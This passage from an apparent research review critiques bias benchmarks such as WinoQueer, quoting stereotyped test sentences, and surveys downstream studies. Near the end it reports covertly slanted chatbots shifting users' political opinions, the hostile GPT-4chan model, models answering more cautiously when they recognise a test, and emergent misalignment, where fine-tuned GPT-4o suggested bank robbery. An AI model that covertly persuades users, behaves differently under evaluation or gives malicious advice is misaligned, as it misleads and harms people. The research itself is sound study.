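A test can also fail because its sentences don't express what its designers intended. *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues, 2021) examines four bias benchmarks, including CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, as measuring instruments. Nobody can observe stereotyping inside a model directly, so researchers must define it and then choose something observable to stand in for it. The paper lists faults at both steps, and the table gives some of them, each with an example and the closest equivalent in WinoQueer.

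| Fault | Example from the four benchmarks | In WinoQueer |
|---|---|---|
| The groups don't differ in social power | An Italian or a Californian estate agent cheats Carla | Absent, since every pair compares an LGBTQ+ group with a majority |
| The stereotype is harmless or irrelevant | A civil servant is a "bureaucrat" or a "bee keeper" at heart | Rare, since respondents reported the stereotypes as harmful |
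| Several things change at once | "He is Asian and nerdy" and "She is white and outgoing" | Minor, as when "a lesbian" becomes "straight" |
| The groups or attributes aren't comparable | Kolton is stubborn like "an Italian" or "a spoiled brat" | "LGBTQ" against "cis", although many gay people are cis |
| One sentence makes no sense | "Vince was rich so he had very little money" | "No one likes cisgender people because they are faking their identity" |
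| The text is unnatural | "Saudi arabian people wear hair" | "Jessica is a lesbian and just a porn category" |

Felkner and colleagues had people write and check all of WinoQueer, partly because crowdsourced tests had quality problems. Unnatural wording is probably a minor fault here, because both sentences in a pair are equally clumsy and most of the effect cancels out.

An illogical sentence is a more serious problem because it affects only one side of the pair. Hardly anyone accuses cisgender people of faking their identity, so a model may prefer the transgender version only because it has learned whom the accusation is about. The Dutch test has a similar pair, which says that non-binary people or cis people "do not exist". Such items tend to raise the bias score.

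Knowledge that people make this accusation against trans people is partly the association the test looks for, but a model also needs it to screen posts for abuse. The probabilities don't distinguish a model that recognises a slur from one that will repeat it.

The StereoSet items that Kamruzzaman, Al Monsur and colleagues (2024), in *BanStereoSet*, adapted for Bangla give an idea of how common such faults can be. The researchers kept 681 of the items and repaired five kinds of fault by hand:

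- 58 compared unrelated groups or attributes
- 47 used a harmless or irrelevant stereotype
- 35 had unnatural wording
- 15 offered options that didn't express a stereotype and its opposite
- 9 applied a stereotype about a broad group to a narrower one

If no item had two faults, 164 items were faulty, or about a quarter. The repairs also show how hard it is to write a good item. One repair changed a choice between "good" and "black" African food to the same choice about an African man, which still compares a virtue with a skin colour. CrowS-Pairs has had similar criticism, and NYU MLL, the New York University research group that published it, now refers users to the 2021 paper.

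Blodgett and colleagues also ask whether a model that rates the stereotype as more likely 50% of the time should count as a success, and whether a model should sometimes give both sentences a low probability. WinoQueer can't test for low probabilities, because it only compares the sentences with each other. One model might give "sinful" a probability of about 0.1 after any group's name, and another about 0.0001. If neither favoured a group, both would score 50, although the first would insult people far more often.

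Kamruzzaman and colleagues want scores well below 50 on the StereoSet part of their test because some of its stereotypes are extreme, such as one linking Afghans with "terrorist". That target makes sense for StereoSet, where rejecting the stereotype means choosing a different description of the same group. It doesn't apply to WinoQueer, where the alternative is the same insult about straight or cisgender people.

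### What the pairs leave out

A test in one language may not detect a bias that appears in another. BanStereoSet includes 63 sentences about Bangladeshi cities, such as one in which people in Dhaka are always "relaxed", "busy" or "funny". When irrelevant answers are excluded, four models chose the stereotype 67% to 82% of the time in Bangla and 12% to 21% of the time in English. The set is small, and the models' strong preference for the opposite of the stereotype in English is hard to explain. BanStereoSet doesn't cover sexual orientation, and the Norwegian, Dutch and German versions of WinoQueer all come from northern and western Europe.

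WinoQueer also treats sexuality and gender identity separately from race and age. No pair describes a Black lesbian or an elderly gay man, so a model could score 50 for lesbians in general and still stereotype Black lesbians. Anyone adding such pairs would also have to choose the comparison group. Comparing a Black lesbian with a straight Black woman measures the effect of sexuality, comparing her with a white lesbian measures the effect of race, and comparing her with a straight white woman combines both effects.

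The German community pairs cover some combinations of gender and sexuality, such as "Asexual women are just prudes", and include small groups such as agender and demisexual people. WinoQueer lacks neopronouns such as "zie", so a model that handles "she" and "they" well could fail with neopronouns and still get the same score.

Other experiences don't fit the templates at all, so Beuk and Spanakis had to leave out some of their respondents' answers. One English predicate they dropped reads "they are that if I'm with another woman it doesn't count". It seems to come from a woman who had been told that her relationships with women weren't real. The template requires a trait of a group, but this answer describes a belief about relationships, so the resulting predicate made no sense.

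A model can cause harm without expressing a stereotype. For example, it can erase non-binary people by writing stories and forms in which everybody is a man or a woman. WinoQueer can't detect this because every test sentence already contains an identity label, and the score excludes the label's probability to keep word frequency from affecting the result.

The test also misses misgendering. A sentence may say that Jessica is transgender and confused, but it ends before the model has to refer to her again. The score would be the same even if the model would call her "he" in the next sentence.

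### Why a low score is weaker evidence than a high one

Felkner and colleagues treat a high WinoQueer score, but not a low one, as evidence about what a model has learned, because many of the test's faults pull scores towards 50. Opposite preferences cancel, a model that can't understand the sentences chooses at random, and a stereotype outside the test has no effect. But a score of 90 over thousands of pairs requires a consistent preference and can't be due to chance.

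That preference still isn't necessarily a prejudice, because an unfamiliar label such as "cis" or an illogical comparison sentence can also produce it. A high score is therefore a reason to examine the sentence pairs. The evidence of prejudice is much stronger if the score stays high with both majority labels and on accusations that would make sense about anyone.

A competence check can rule out the possibility that a model's bias score is near 50 only because the model handles the language poorly. WinoQueer has no such check. *AmchiBias* (2026), which tests in English and Konkani for stereotypes about groups in the Indian state of Goa, adapts StereoSet's language score for this purpose. If a model's language score is near 50, its bias score means very little. *AmchiBias* also uses Kauf and Ivanova's correction for words that a model splits into fragments.

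Even a competent model that scores 50 for every identity could have learned stereotypes that the test doesn't include. The English survey had 295 respondents, yet a survey of only 43 people in the Netherlands added 22 stereotypes that it had missed, and some of them, such as "want attention", aren't particularly Dutch. Beuk and Spanakis therefore don't define a fair score. They use the results only to compare models and identities within the Dutch test, and they warn developers not to present a low score as proof that a model is unbiased.

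## Whether a lower score carries over to what models do

What a model does with a user's text or question affects that user, but a WinoQueer score doesn't measure it. Downstream tests measure bias in how a model performs a task or in the text it produces. Fine-tuning looks much less effective on these tests than on WinoQueer.

### The same stereotypes in an entailment task

The most direct comparison is the 2025 study in which Felkner and colleagues tested nine of the WinoQueer models on the same stereotypes with a different task, textual entailment. In this task, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). Each test item has two alternative first sentences, such as "James is queer" and "James is heterosexual", and one second sentence, such as "James is a danger to children". The right answer is always neutral,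 because James's sexuality has no bearing on whether he is dangerous.

The researchers built 38,144 of these triples from WinoQueer's names, labels and predicates. To teach each model the task, they then added a small classifier and trained the whole model on MNLI, a set of about 400,000 labelled sentence pairs on everyday subjects. They did this for three versions of every model: the original, one fine-tuned on news and one fine-tuned on tweets.

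Their main score, M1, is the percentage of triples in which:

P(entailment | LGBTQ+ sentence) > P(entailment | majority sentence)

As with WinoQueer, 50 means no overall preference. The table sets the entailment scores beside the change in each model's WinoQueer score.

| Model | WinoQueer, change after tweets | Entailment, before | Entailment, after news | Entailment, after tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
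| BERT-base, uncased | −33.4 | 62.5 | 51.3 | 51.4 |
| BERT-base, cased | −6.6 | 51.3 | 53.3 | 49.3 |
| BERT-large, uncased | −21.0 | 69.4 | 63.9 | 65.5 |
| BERT-large, cased | −13.8 | 63.2 | 79.5 | 70.7 |
| RoBERTa-base | −14.8 | 73.5 | 77.2 | 77.7 |
| RoBERTa-large | −12.6 | 72.6 | 72.9 | 65.4 |
| GPT-2 | −23.2 | 57.9 | 52.9 | 56.2 |
| GPT-2 Medium | −17.1 | 59.9 | 60.5 | 72.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | −29.4 | 60.5 | 58.1 | 48.3 |
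| Average | −19.1 | 63.4 | 63.3 | 61.9 |

Training these nine models on the tweets lowered their average WinoQueer score from 67.1 to 48.0, but their average entailment score fell only from 63.4 to 61.9. Training on the news left the average entailment score almost unchanged. Entailment scores rose for three models after training on the tweets and for five after training on the news. Training BERT-large cased on the news lowered its WinoQueer score by 12 points but raised its entailment score by 16.

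After training on the tweets, the average distance from 50 also fell more on WinoQueer (from 17.1 to 8.1 points) than on entailment (from 13.4 to 12.4).

WinoQueer and entailment scores may be somewhat related. BERT-base uncased and GPT-2 XL had the largest drops on both. Across the nine models, the changes in the two scores after fine-tuning on the tweets have a correlation of about 0.55, though with so few models that could be chance. Felkner and colleagues compared the scores themselves rather than the changes, using three versions of each of the six BERT and RoBERTa models. They tried eight ways of scoring the entailment task. The highest R² with WinoQueer was 0.328, so WinoQueer scores accounted for at most a third of the variation in entailment scores.

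The entailment task also revealed stereotypes that remained after fine-tuning. The researchers sorted the predicates into 18 categories. For two of these, drug use and being unnatural or abnormal, the entailment difference stayed well above the typical value in almost all the fine-tuned models. The same two categories scored no worse than the rest on WinoQueer.

### How far to trust the entailment scores

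Entailment is closer to real use than comparing the probabilities of two sentences, but M1, like WinoQueer, counts a difference in probability however small it is. If a model gives entailment a probability of 0.002 for the queer James and 0.001 for the straight one, it outputs "neutral" both times, and the triple still counts as biased. Some of the 61.9 may come from differences that would never change the model's output.

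Other scoring rules avoid this. One counts the triples in which the model gives entailment a probability above 0.5 for the LGBTQ+ sentence, though it ignores the majority sentence. Another counts those in which the model answers "entailment" for the LGBTQ+ sentence and "contradiction" for the majority sentence. But the eight rules give different results, and only five of the 28 pairs of rules had an R² above 0.5.

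The highest, 0.955, is between two rules that are nearly the same. If E, N and C are the probabilities of entailment, neutral and contradiction, one rule compares E − C for the two sentences and the other compares E − N/2 − C. Since the three probabilities add up to 1, the second expression equals (3E − C − 1)/2, which gives entailment three times as much weight relative to contradiction as the first rule does.

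Results on the entailment task also depend on wording. In the mutual-information analysis described earlier, the single predicate "are deviant" was one of the most informative features for this task, just ahead of the majority label "straight". Whether a model had been fine-tuned on news or tweets was not among the top fifteen features, although it was near the top for WinoQueer. Either the fine-tuning did little for this task, or the noise from individual words hides its effect.

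Some items also have a logical flaw. In the plural version, "Some people are LGBTQ+" comes before "Some people are sinful", but the two sentences can refer to different people.

The biggest uncertainty is whether the MNLI training undid the effect of the earlier training on news or tweets. The MNLI stage went through 400,000 examples four times and adjusted every parameter. Measuring the WinoQueer scores again after this stage would show whether the earlier change survived. Each model also had only one training run, so it is impossible to tell whether a drop of 1.5 points is more than random variation.

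Developers normally train a model like BERT for a particular task before they use it, though, so training on the tweets first and the task second is realistic. If the task training removes the benefit of the tweets, the tweets don't help the people whose posts or applications the finished system sorts.

### Earlier comparisons

Doubts about whether bias scores predict behaviour are older than WinoQueer. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) studied the word embeddings that older systems relied on. The usual bias score for embeddings measures whether, for example, words for men lie closer to words about careers than words for women do. The researchers raised and lowered this score in many sets of embeddings, built systems from them and measured how much worse each system did for one group than another.

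Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues compared bias in word embeddings with bias in two kinds of system that used them. One worked out whom a pronoun refers to, and the other detected hate speech, in English and in Spanish. For pronouns, the two measures of bias correlated moderately with each other when the system used one type of embedding, but did not correlate when it used another. In Spanish, more biased embeddings were not associated with more bias against women in the hate-speech system under any condition. The researchers advised testing applications directly.

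A later reanalysis, *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024), suggests that part of the problem was a mismatch between the tests. When the researchers took the words for the embedding score from the downstream test, they found moderate to high correlations for pronouns, but still little or none for hate speech. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) discusses an earlier study of a language model that found a strong correlation when it computed both measures from the same dataset. The correlation disappeared (r² = 0.025) when the model's internal bias was measured with a different dataset.

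A bias score therefore seems to predict behaviour best when both tests use the same words. The entailment task takes its names, labels and predicates from WinoQueer, so the weak correlation there is more worrying than it would be for a task with different wording.

Results for models like BERT are no better. *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (2022) compared 19 models and found that the two kinds of measure don't necessarily correlate, even after corrections for mismatched tests and noisy data. In *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*, Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (2021) trained five models to predict people's occupations from short biographies and measured the difference in accuracy between men and women. CrowS-Pairs, the source of WinoQueer's scoring rule, predicted that difference less well than some other measures.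 Five models are too few to rank the measures reliably, but a more basic problem is that two supposedly meaningless templates for measuring gender bias, "There is the ___" and "The ___ is there", gave results with a slight negative correlation.

Agreement between two probability measures wouldn't show that a lower score carries over to what models do, either. *An Empirical Study of Metrics to Measure Representational Harms* (Hosseini, Palangi and Awadallah, 2023) reports that its measure correlates with most existing ones for gender. The measure compares harmful sentences about a group with harmless ones, and a score of 1 means that every harmful sentence is less likely under the model. For LGBTQ people, all 24 models scored between 0.27 and 0.41, which suggests that the harmful sentences were usually more likely. Yet in every family of models, they were less likely on average. The formula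 divides a sentence's perplexity, which is high for unlikely text, by a toxicity rating from 1 to 5. This makes harmful sentences look more likely than they are and probably accounts for much of the low score.

*Bias in Language Models* (2024) makes the comparison with seven models trained to follow instructions, which are closer to chatbots. It matched three standard tests of stereotypes about gender and occupation with three writing tasks: bedtime stories for children, descriptions of imaginary users and exercises for people learning English. The model that looked least biased on a standard test was also the least biased in the writing task only as often as chance would predict, so the standard tests would not have helped a developer choose the least biased model for these tasks.

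### What models write when someone comes out

*The Root Shapes the Fruit* is the fullest study of text about transgender and nonbinary people, and it also uses WinoQueer. It tests two sizes each of Llama and Pythia in four versions, for a total of 16 models. The versions are the original model, one with supervised fine-tuning, one with preference tuning (DPO) and one with both. The preference data came from three public datasets meant to make models helpful and harmless.

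The prompts come from TANGO, a dataset in which people disclose their gender. The researchers combined 100 names, 50 gender identities and 18 ways of disclosing them into 90,000 openings, such as "Alex came out as genderfluid and". Each model wrote five continuations of every opening, each up to 200 tokens long. A classifier then labeled the text's portrayal of the person as positive, negative or neutral.

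The table shows the percentage of negative portrayals for transgender, nonbinary and other gender-diverse people, minus the percentage for people described as a man, woman, boy or girl.

| Model | Original | Supervised only | Preference only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 14.73 | 14.58 | 10.90 | 14.73 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 11.34 | 12.53 | 7.98 | 15.51 |
| Llama 7B | 7.02 | 10.16 | 6.84 | 13.59 |
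| Llama 13B | 3.86 | 12.28 | 9.48 | 13.06 |

Llama 13B started with the smallest gap, 3.86 points. Supervised fine-tuning widened it to 12.28, and preference tuning then widened it to 13.06. In Llama 7B and the larger Pythia, preference tuning added about three points to the gap left by supervised fine-tuning.

Preference tuning alone clearly narrowed the gap in both Pythia models. The paper also reports a significant improvement for Llama 7B, but that model's gap fell by only 0.18 points, far less than the margin of error. In Llama 13B, the gap more than doubled.

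A possible explanation is that the two methods learn differently from the same preference data. The data include conversations in which someone asks for insults about transgender people, each with a better and a worse reply. DPO learns from the contrast between the replies, while supervised fine-tuning learns only from the better one, which can still be bad. The researchers did not test this explanation. For example, they could have removed those conversations and trained again.

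In one of their examples, about a person named Gentle "living as an out and proud bigender person", the original Llama 13B wrote about a slow but important transition. After preference tuning, it wrote that Gentle was living a lie and feared being fired. The classifier's probability of a negative portrayal rose from 5% to over 90%.

A classifier that looks for negative portrayals may not distinguish Gentle's fear of losing a job, which reflects badly on employers, from an insult to Gentle. The researchers read 100 texts per model that had shifted sharply in this way. The most common themes were social rejection, hardship and sex, and about a fifth of the texts fitted none of their categories of harm. Stories of hardship can be sympathetic, but a model that writes them mainly about transgender and nonbinary people still portrays those people unequally.

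Some texts in the comparison group may also be about trans people, because a person who "came out as a man" is quite likely to be a trans man.

### WinoQueer as a test of preference tuning

The WinoQueer figures mentioned earlier come from the same study. They measure how often preference tuning raised the probability of a stereotype more when it was about a transgender or nonbinary person than when it was about someone from the majority. In DPO, a larger rise means a higher implicit reward. For Llama 13B, the rise was larger for the transgender or nonbinary person in 74.40% of pairs with preference tuning alone and in 91.53% when supervised fine-tuning came first.

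The paper presents these figures and the TANGO results as signs of the same amplification. The reward measures a change during preference tuning, so comparing the TANGO gap before and after that stage would test this claim directly.

| Model and starting point | Stereotype about a trans or nonbinary person had the higher reward | Change in the TANGO gap during preference tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B, original | 57.70% | −3.83 |
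| Pythia 2.8B, supervised | 50.74% | +0.15 |
| Pythia 6.9B, original | 71.58% | −3.36 |
| Pythia 6.9B, supervised | 61.00% | +2.98 |
| Llama 7B, original | 83.45% | −0.18 |
| Llama 7B, supervised | 77.65% | +3.43 |
| Llama 13B, original | 74.40% | +5.62 |
| Llama 13B, supervised | 91.53% | +0.78 |

The correlation between the two columns is only about 0.2. The model with the most extreme reward, 91.53%, showed almost no change in what it wrote about people coming out. In the larger Pythia, the reward favoured the stereotype in 72% of pairs, but the gap in the model's writing narrowed by more than three points. Eight models are too few to rule out a real connection, but the WinoQueer figures would have been a poor guide to which models had started to write more negatively.

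### Two ways to test for misgendering

Misgendering allows a closer comparison, because researchers can turn the same item into a probability test and a writing test. Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues did this in *Agree to Disagree?* (2025), using three datasets and six models from the Llama, OLMo and Mixtral families. In the probability test, a program fills a gap with "he", "she", "they" and "xe" in turn, and the pronoun that makes the text most likely according to the model counts as its choice. In the writing test, the model continues the text and the program checks the first pronoun in the continuation. The two tests gave different results on 20.2% of items, and on 24.2% of those about people who use "xe".

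Both tests can be accurate even when they disagree. Suppose a model gives "they" a probability of 0.6 and "she" 0.4 for someone who uses "they". The model passes the probability test every time, but sampling from those probabilities will produce "she" in about 40% of the texts.

Agreement between the tests depended on where the sentences came from. For MISGENDERED, a dataset of hand-written templates, the correlation was between −0.05 and 0.18. For a set of TANGO prompts about pronouns, it was between 0.40 and 0.76, but the researchers had built that probability test by removing the pronoun from the model's own continuations, so some agreement was almost guaranteed. The MISGENDERED result is more relevant to WinoQueer, which also uses hand-written templates.

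Two of the researchers also read 2,400 of the generated texts. The automatic check missed some misgendering that came later in a text, and it wrongly counted pronouns that referred to somebody else. Models often avoided pronouns by repeating the person's name. Some misgendered people without using a wrong pronoun. For example, after a prompt gave Elizabeth's pronouns as "he/him/his", they stated that Elizabeth was a girl. Subramonian and colleagues recommend choosing a test that matches the intended use, such as a probability test for a system that ranks existing sentences or a test of generated text for a chatbot.

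Researchers still often use probability tests to study pronouns. *GRUFF* (Mewes, Lauscher and Gautam, 2026) uses one for German, where nouns and articles also show gender. The seven models tested matched "er" and "sie" to masculine and feminine nouns almost perfectly. After gender-neutral nouns, they almost never chose the neopronouns "xier" and "en" unless the text had already used them. Adding a second person with different pronouns caused many more errors, mostly because the models gave the first person the second one's pronoun. The paper cites 2026 work by Gautam in which reasoning models, tested in English, barely beat chance when a text mentioned several people. A WinoQueer score would not predict this problem, which someone who uses "xe" could easily run into when asking a chatbot to summarise a meeting.

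### Chatbots that can decline to answer

Pair scores are harder to interpret for a chatbot than for BERT. WinoQueer gives the model no opportunity to refuse, so a chatbot that always declines to insult gay people could still score 90. Companies that offer a model only through their own service often don't release the probabilities needed to calculate a score, so outsiders may be unable to test it.

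When a stereotype test asks a model for an answer, the model may recognise the test and answer more cautiously than it would answer an ordinary user. Testers can reduce this risk by giving the model an ordinary task and changing a single detail between prompts, which hides the comparison.

Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, took this approach with eight recent models. The study concerns social class in Chile, where some surnames are associated with the elite, and not LGBTQ+ people. It measured three things:

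- **Forced association.** The model had to divide 100 points among possible social backgrounds for a surname.
- **Optional association.** The model could instead say that a surname was not enough to go on.
- **Decisions.** The model scored people for university places, jobs, research fellowships or legal aid. The evidence about each person stayed the same, and only the name changed.

When forced to guess, the eight models gave elite surnames 6 to 62 more points for high status than they gave common ones. The gap was largest for Gemini 3.6 Flash. When allowed to decline, four of the models declined every time, including GPT-5.4 Mini and Qwen 3.7 Max.

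The decisions hardly changed with the surname. For five models, including Gemini, the difference between elite and common names was reliably smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation. Only Llama 4 Maverick showed a statistically significant effect in favour of elite names, of about a tenth of a standard deviation. Across the eight models, the correlation between association and decisions was 0.20.

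That correlation is weak evidence by itself. With only eight models, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8, and almost no model favoured elite names, so there was little preferential treatment for the associations to predict. There is stronger evidence that a model can have a large association and still treat the two groups of applicants almost identically.

This doesn't show that the bias WinoQueer measures is harmless. The applications contained clear evidence, and a stereotype may have more influence when a model has little information about a person. A test of decisions also can't detect whether a model writes demeaning stories. An equivalent study for LGBTQ+ people would be easy to design. Models could score applications that are identical except that some mention running a university's LGBTQ+ society and others mention running its chess club.

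### Slang and advice

*Guardrails, not Guidance* (Tint, 2025) examined how chatbots respond to queer users' language, using a classifier to label the emotions in replies from seven models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.2. One experiment used 1,398 pairs of Quora questions with the same meaning but different wording. In each pair, one version was more heteronormative, meaning that it took heterosexuality or traditional gender roles for granted. Those versions tended to get more neutral replies, and Tint suggests that these questions triggered the models' safety training. However, GPT-4o chose which version counted as more heteronormative, and one of its choices was a question about why people hate Hillary Clinton.

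A second experiment measured how close 500 random pairs of Quora questions were in meaning to 57 queer slang terms. In all seven models, questions closer to the slang got replies with more negative emotion and less positive emotion. This result is hard to interpret because few random questions are likely to contain any queer slang, and Tint didn't compare queer slang with other slang. The models may simply respond differently to informal language. A better test would be to ask a model the same question in standard English, in queer slang and in some other slang.

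The closest evidence on advice is the mental-health study of ChatGPT described earlier, in which some answers dwelt unnecessarily on a user's LGBTQIA+ identity. A model could do this without favoring any of WinoQueer's stereotypes, so fine-tuning it to a score of 50 would not guarantee that it had stopped.

### Which bias tests developers publish

Companies often release a model with a document, sometimes called a system card, that lists the safety tests they ran. *The Root Shapes the Fruit* surveyed these documents for 15 leading families of chat models from the period of GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. The most common method was red teaming, in which people try to provoke harmful output, but companies differed widely in how much they reported about it. For three of the families, companies reported no bias testing.

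Five families reported results on BBQ, a multiple-choice test of stereotypes whose questions include transgender men and women. Discrim-Eval measures discrimination in hypothetical decisions and includes "non-binary" as a category. The remaining gender tests covered only men and women. Two families listed only TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods and doesn't measure bias against particular groups. No family listed WinoQueer or TANGO.

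The paper argues that the popular tests would miss the harms it found, and their coverage supports this. A test that contains only men and women can't detect a 13-point gap in how a model portrays nonbinary people. Newer models have since replaced those in the survey, so the survey records which tests were standard at the time. The decision questions in Discrim-Eval are the closest of the published tests to what a hiring or lending system would do. A company that sells a writing assistant would learn more from prompts like TANGO's.

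## Risks of models tuned to one group or person

Fine-tuning makes a model assign higher probability to its training text, whatever the content, so the procedure that lowered WinoQueer scores can also raise them. Developers with good intentions can also do harm if their model caricatures the group it is meant to represent, changes in ways they didn't plan, or only repeats what a user already believes.

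### Hostile and partisan models

In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a YouTuber and AI researcher, fine-tuned the open model GPT-J on millions of posts from /pol/, a board known for hateful content on the anonymous forum 4chan. The resulting model, GPT-4chan, reproduced the board's racism and homophobia along with its style. Kilcher ran a bot that posted the model's output on /pol/ without telling the other users, and he put the model on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. Hugging Face first restricted access to the model and then disabled access entirely. More than 300 people signed a petition condemning the experiment.

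*Personalisation within bounds* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) cites GPT-4chan as an example of malicious use. Kilcher made it from an open model and a dataset that other researchers had already published, which shows how little is needed to build a hostile model. The case gives little evidence about harm to readers, because the board was already full of similar posts.

In this case, a hosting company also had to decide what to do about a model. *Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) examines incidents at Hugging Face and two similar sites, GitHub and Civitai. Models are hard to moderate because they can contain objectionable material and also serve as general tools. The sites have responded with licences, access restrictions, automated moderation and open policy-making, which Gorwa and Veale consider important but limited. For example, disabling a model's page does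 not remove copies people have already downloaded.

A political slant is harder to notice than open hatred. CommunityLM and OpinionGPT showed that developers can train a model to have such a slant, but not whether it changes anyone's mind. Fisher, Feng and colleagues tested this in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024) with 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats recruited online. They randomly assigned each participant to a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5, without saying it might be slanted. They used hidden instructions to produce the slant because fine-tuning would have required a lot of training data.

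In one task, participants gave their opinions on two obscure topics, discussed them with the model and then gave their opinions again. Conservatives tend to support one of the topics, such as covenant marriage, and liberals the other, such as multifamily housing. The table, calculated from the published coefficients, compares other participants' odds of a more conservative change of opinion with the odds for people who used the neutral model. A figure of 2 means the odds were twice as high.

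| Participants | Slant of the model | Topic conservatives support | Topic liberals support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | Liberal | 0.43 | 1.01 |
| Democrats | Conservative | 2.66 | 4.22 |
| Republicans | Liberal | 0.45 | 1.22 |
| Republicans | Conservative | 1.21 | 4.14 |

All the effects were statistically significant except the three closest to 1. Republicans probably had little room to become more favourable to conservative topics. On the liberal topics, the neutral model also moved members of both parties in a liberal direction, so the liberal version had little additional effect.

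In the other task, participants divided a city's spare funds among four services, got feedback from a model and revised their budgets. Democrats who used the conservative model cut education by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who used the liberal model cut public safety by 6.6 points and raised education by 5.0. These are changes from each person's first budget, so they include any effect that feedback from a neutral model would have had. Four of the eight average changes, one per service in each of these two groups, differed significantly from the neutral model's results at the 5% level.

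Fisher and colleagues found that just over half of the people given a slanted model noticed the slant, but they found no sign that noticing protected them. People who said they knew more than most about AI were somewhat less affected in a few comparisons, but this was only a correlation.

The study measured opinions immediately after a conversation that averaged five exchanges, so the effects may have faded within days. Few people had firm views on the topics, and the hidden instructions told the model which side to take on each. A model fine-tuned on partisan text might be less consistent and so less persuasive. But a few lines of instructions were enough to shift opinions, so restricting fine-tuning would not remove the risk.

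### Speaking for a group as an outsider would

People rarely state their race, gender or disability in what they write online. When a page does mention a blind person, the writer may well be sighted, so a model told to answer as a blind person may reproduce what sighted people say about blind people. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) tested this with 3,200 people, 16 identities and four models, including GPT-4. Some people answered as themselves, and others as they imagined a member of another group would. The researchers then measured which set the models' answers resembled more.

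The study used six measures of similarity on each of the four models, making 24 comparisons per question for each group. When the question was what life is like for the group in America, the models' answers were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations than to members' own answers in 16 of the 24 comparisons for non-binary people, 18 for people with impaired vision, and 23 for white people. On two political questions, this happened in 32 of 48 comparisons for non-binary people and 27 of 48 for people with impaired vision. One answer about immigration, written as a person with impaired vision, dwelt on not being able to see the crowds at the border. Naming an identity made little difference in tasks such as judging whether a message was toxic.

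The models' answers were also less varied than people's on nearly every measure. When asked the same question 100 times, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 typically took only three of the five possible positions. When answering as non-binary people, the models repeatedly mentioned the difficulty of having their pronouns ignored. Among the human participants, one non-binary person used both "he" and "they", and another described misconceptions about who "qualifies" as non-binary.

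Changing the prompt helped only a little. Prompting the model with a name common among Black Americans, instead of the label "Black man" or "Black woman", usually brought its answers closer to those of Black participants. Making GPT-4's word choice more random increased variety, but its text became nonsense before it was as varied as people's answers.

The study did not test fine-tuning, and whether it would help depends on what causes the lack of variety. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson blame the training loss, which they say rewards the most likely text. This is doubtful because, as the earlier survey example showed, such a loss is lowest when the model gives each answer the same probability as people do. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) make the same argument in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* and suspect that the cause is the later training that turns a model into an assistant.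 They compared the distributions of models' and people's answers before and after that training. In the table, 0 means the two distributions are identical.

| Model | US opinions, before | US opinions, after | Japanese opinions, before | Japanese opinions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama (Tulu version) | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
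| Gemma 7B | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| GPT-3 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.43 |

After assistant training, every model's answers moved further from those of both populations. On a personality questionnaire, GPT-3's answers moved closer, though Sorensen and colleagues couldn't confirm that the two versions they compared were the same model before and after that training. If assistant training causes most of the flattening, further training on a group's own answers could plausibly reverse it.

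The studies described earlier give mixed evidence. Fine-tuning on survey answers made the model's answers nearly as varied as people's in one study but only half as varied in Ziaei's. In RedditPersona, the most recognisable text was also the least realistic, as a caricature would be. None of these studies compared the model's text with outsiders' imitations. Repeating the 2024 experiment with a model trained on members' own writing would show whether such training removes the outsider's view or only adds the group's vocabulary to it.

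### Changes outside the training topic

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment. In their most informative control, described in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), the training data presented the same code as material for a security course, and the effect largely disappeared. The change therefore depended on the intent that the examples implied, not on the code alone.

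In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) repeated the experiment with ordinary advice. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on correct or incorrect answers in subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. Only the incorrect datasets made the model broadly misaligned, and all of them did. After training on bad car advice, the model answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones, so a quick read of the training data might not reveal the problem.

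The leading explanation is that a model learns many kinds of character from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give it. The OpenAI researchers found a pattern of internal activity that increased after the fine-tuning, which they called a "toxic persona". Adding this pattern to the original GPT-4o made it misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models made them behave better. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) traced similar patterns in four open models to web text about villains and domination. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, blocking a small set of such patterns during fine-tuning cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero.

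Fine-tuning may also cause emergent misalignment by overwriting earlier safety training, a possibility discussed in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026). The paper cites earlier work showing that even harmless fine-tuning can weaken that training. But lost safety training can't be the whole explanation, because the OpenAI researchers found about as much emergent misalignment in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training.

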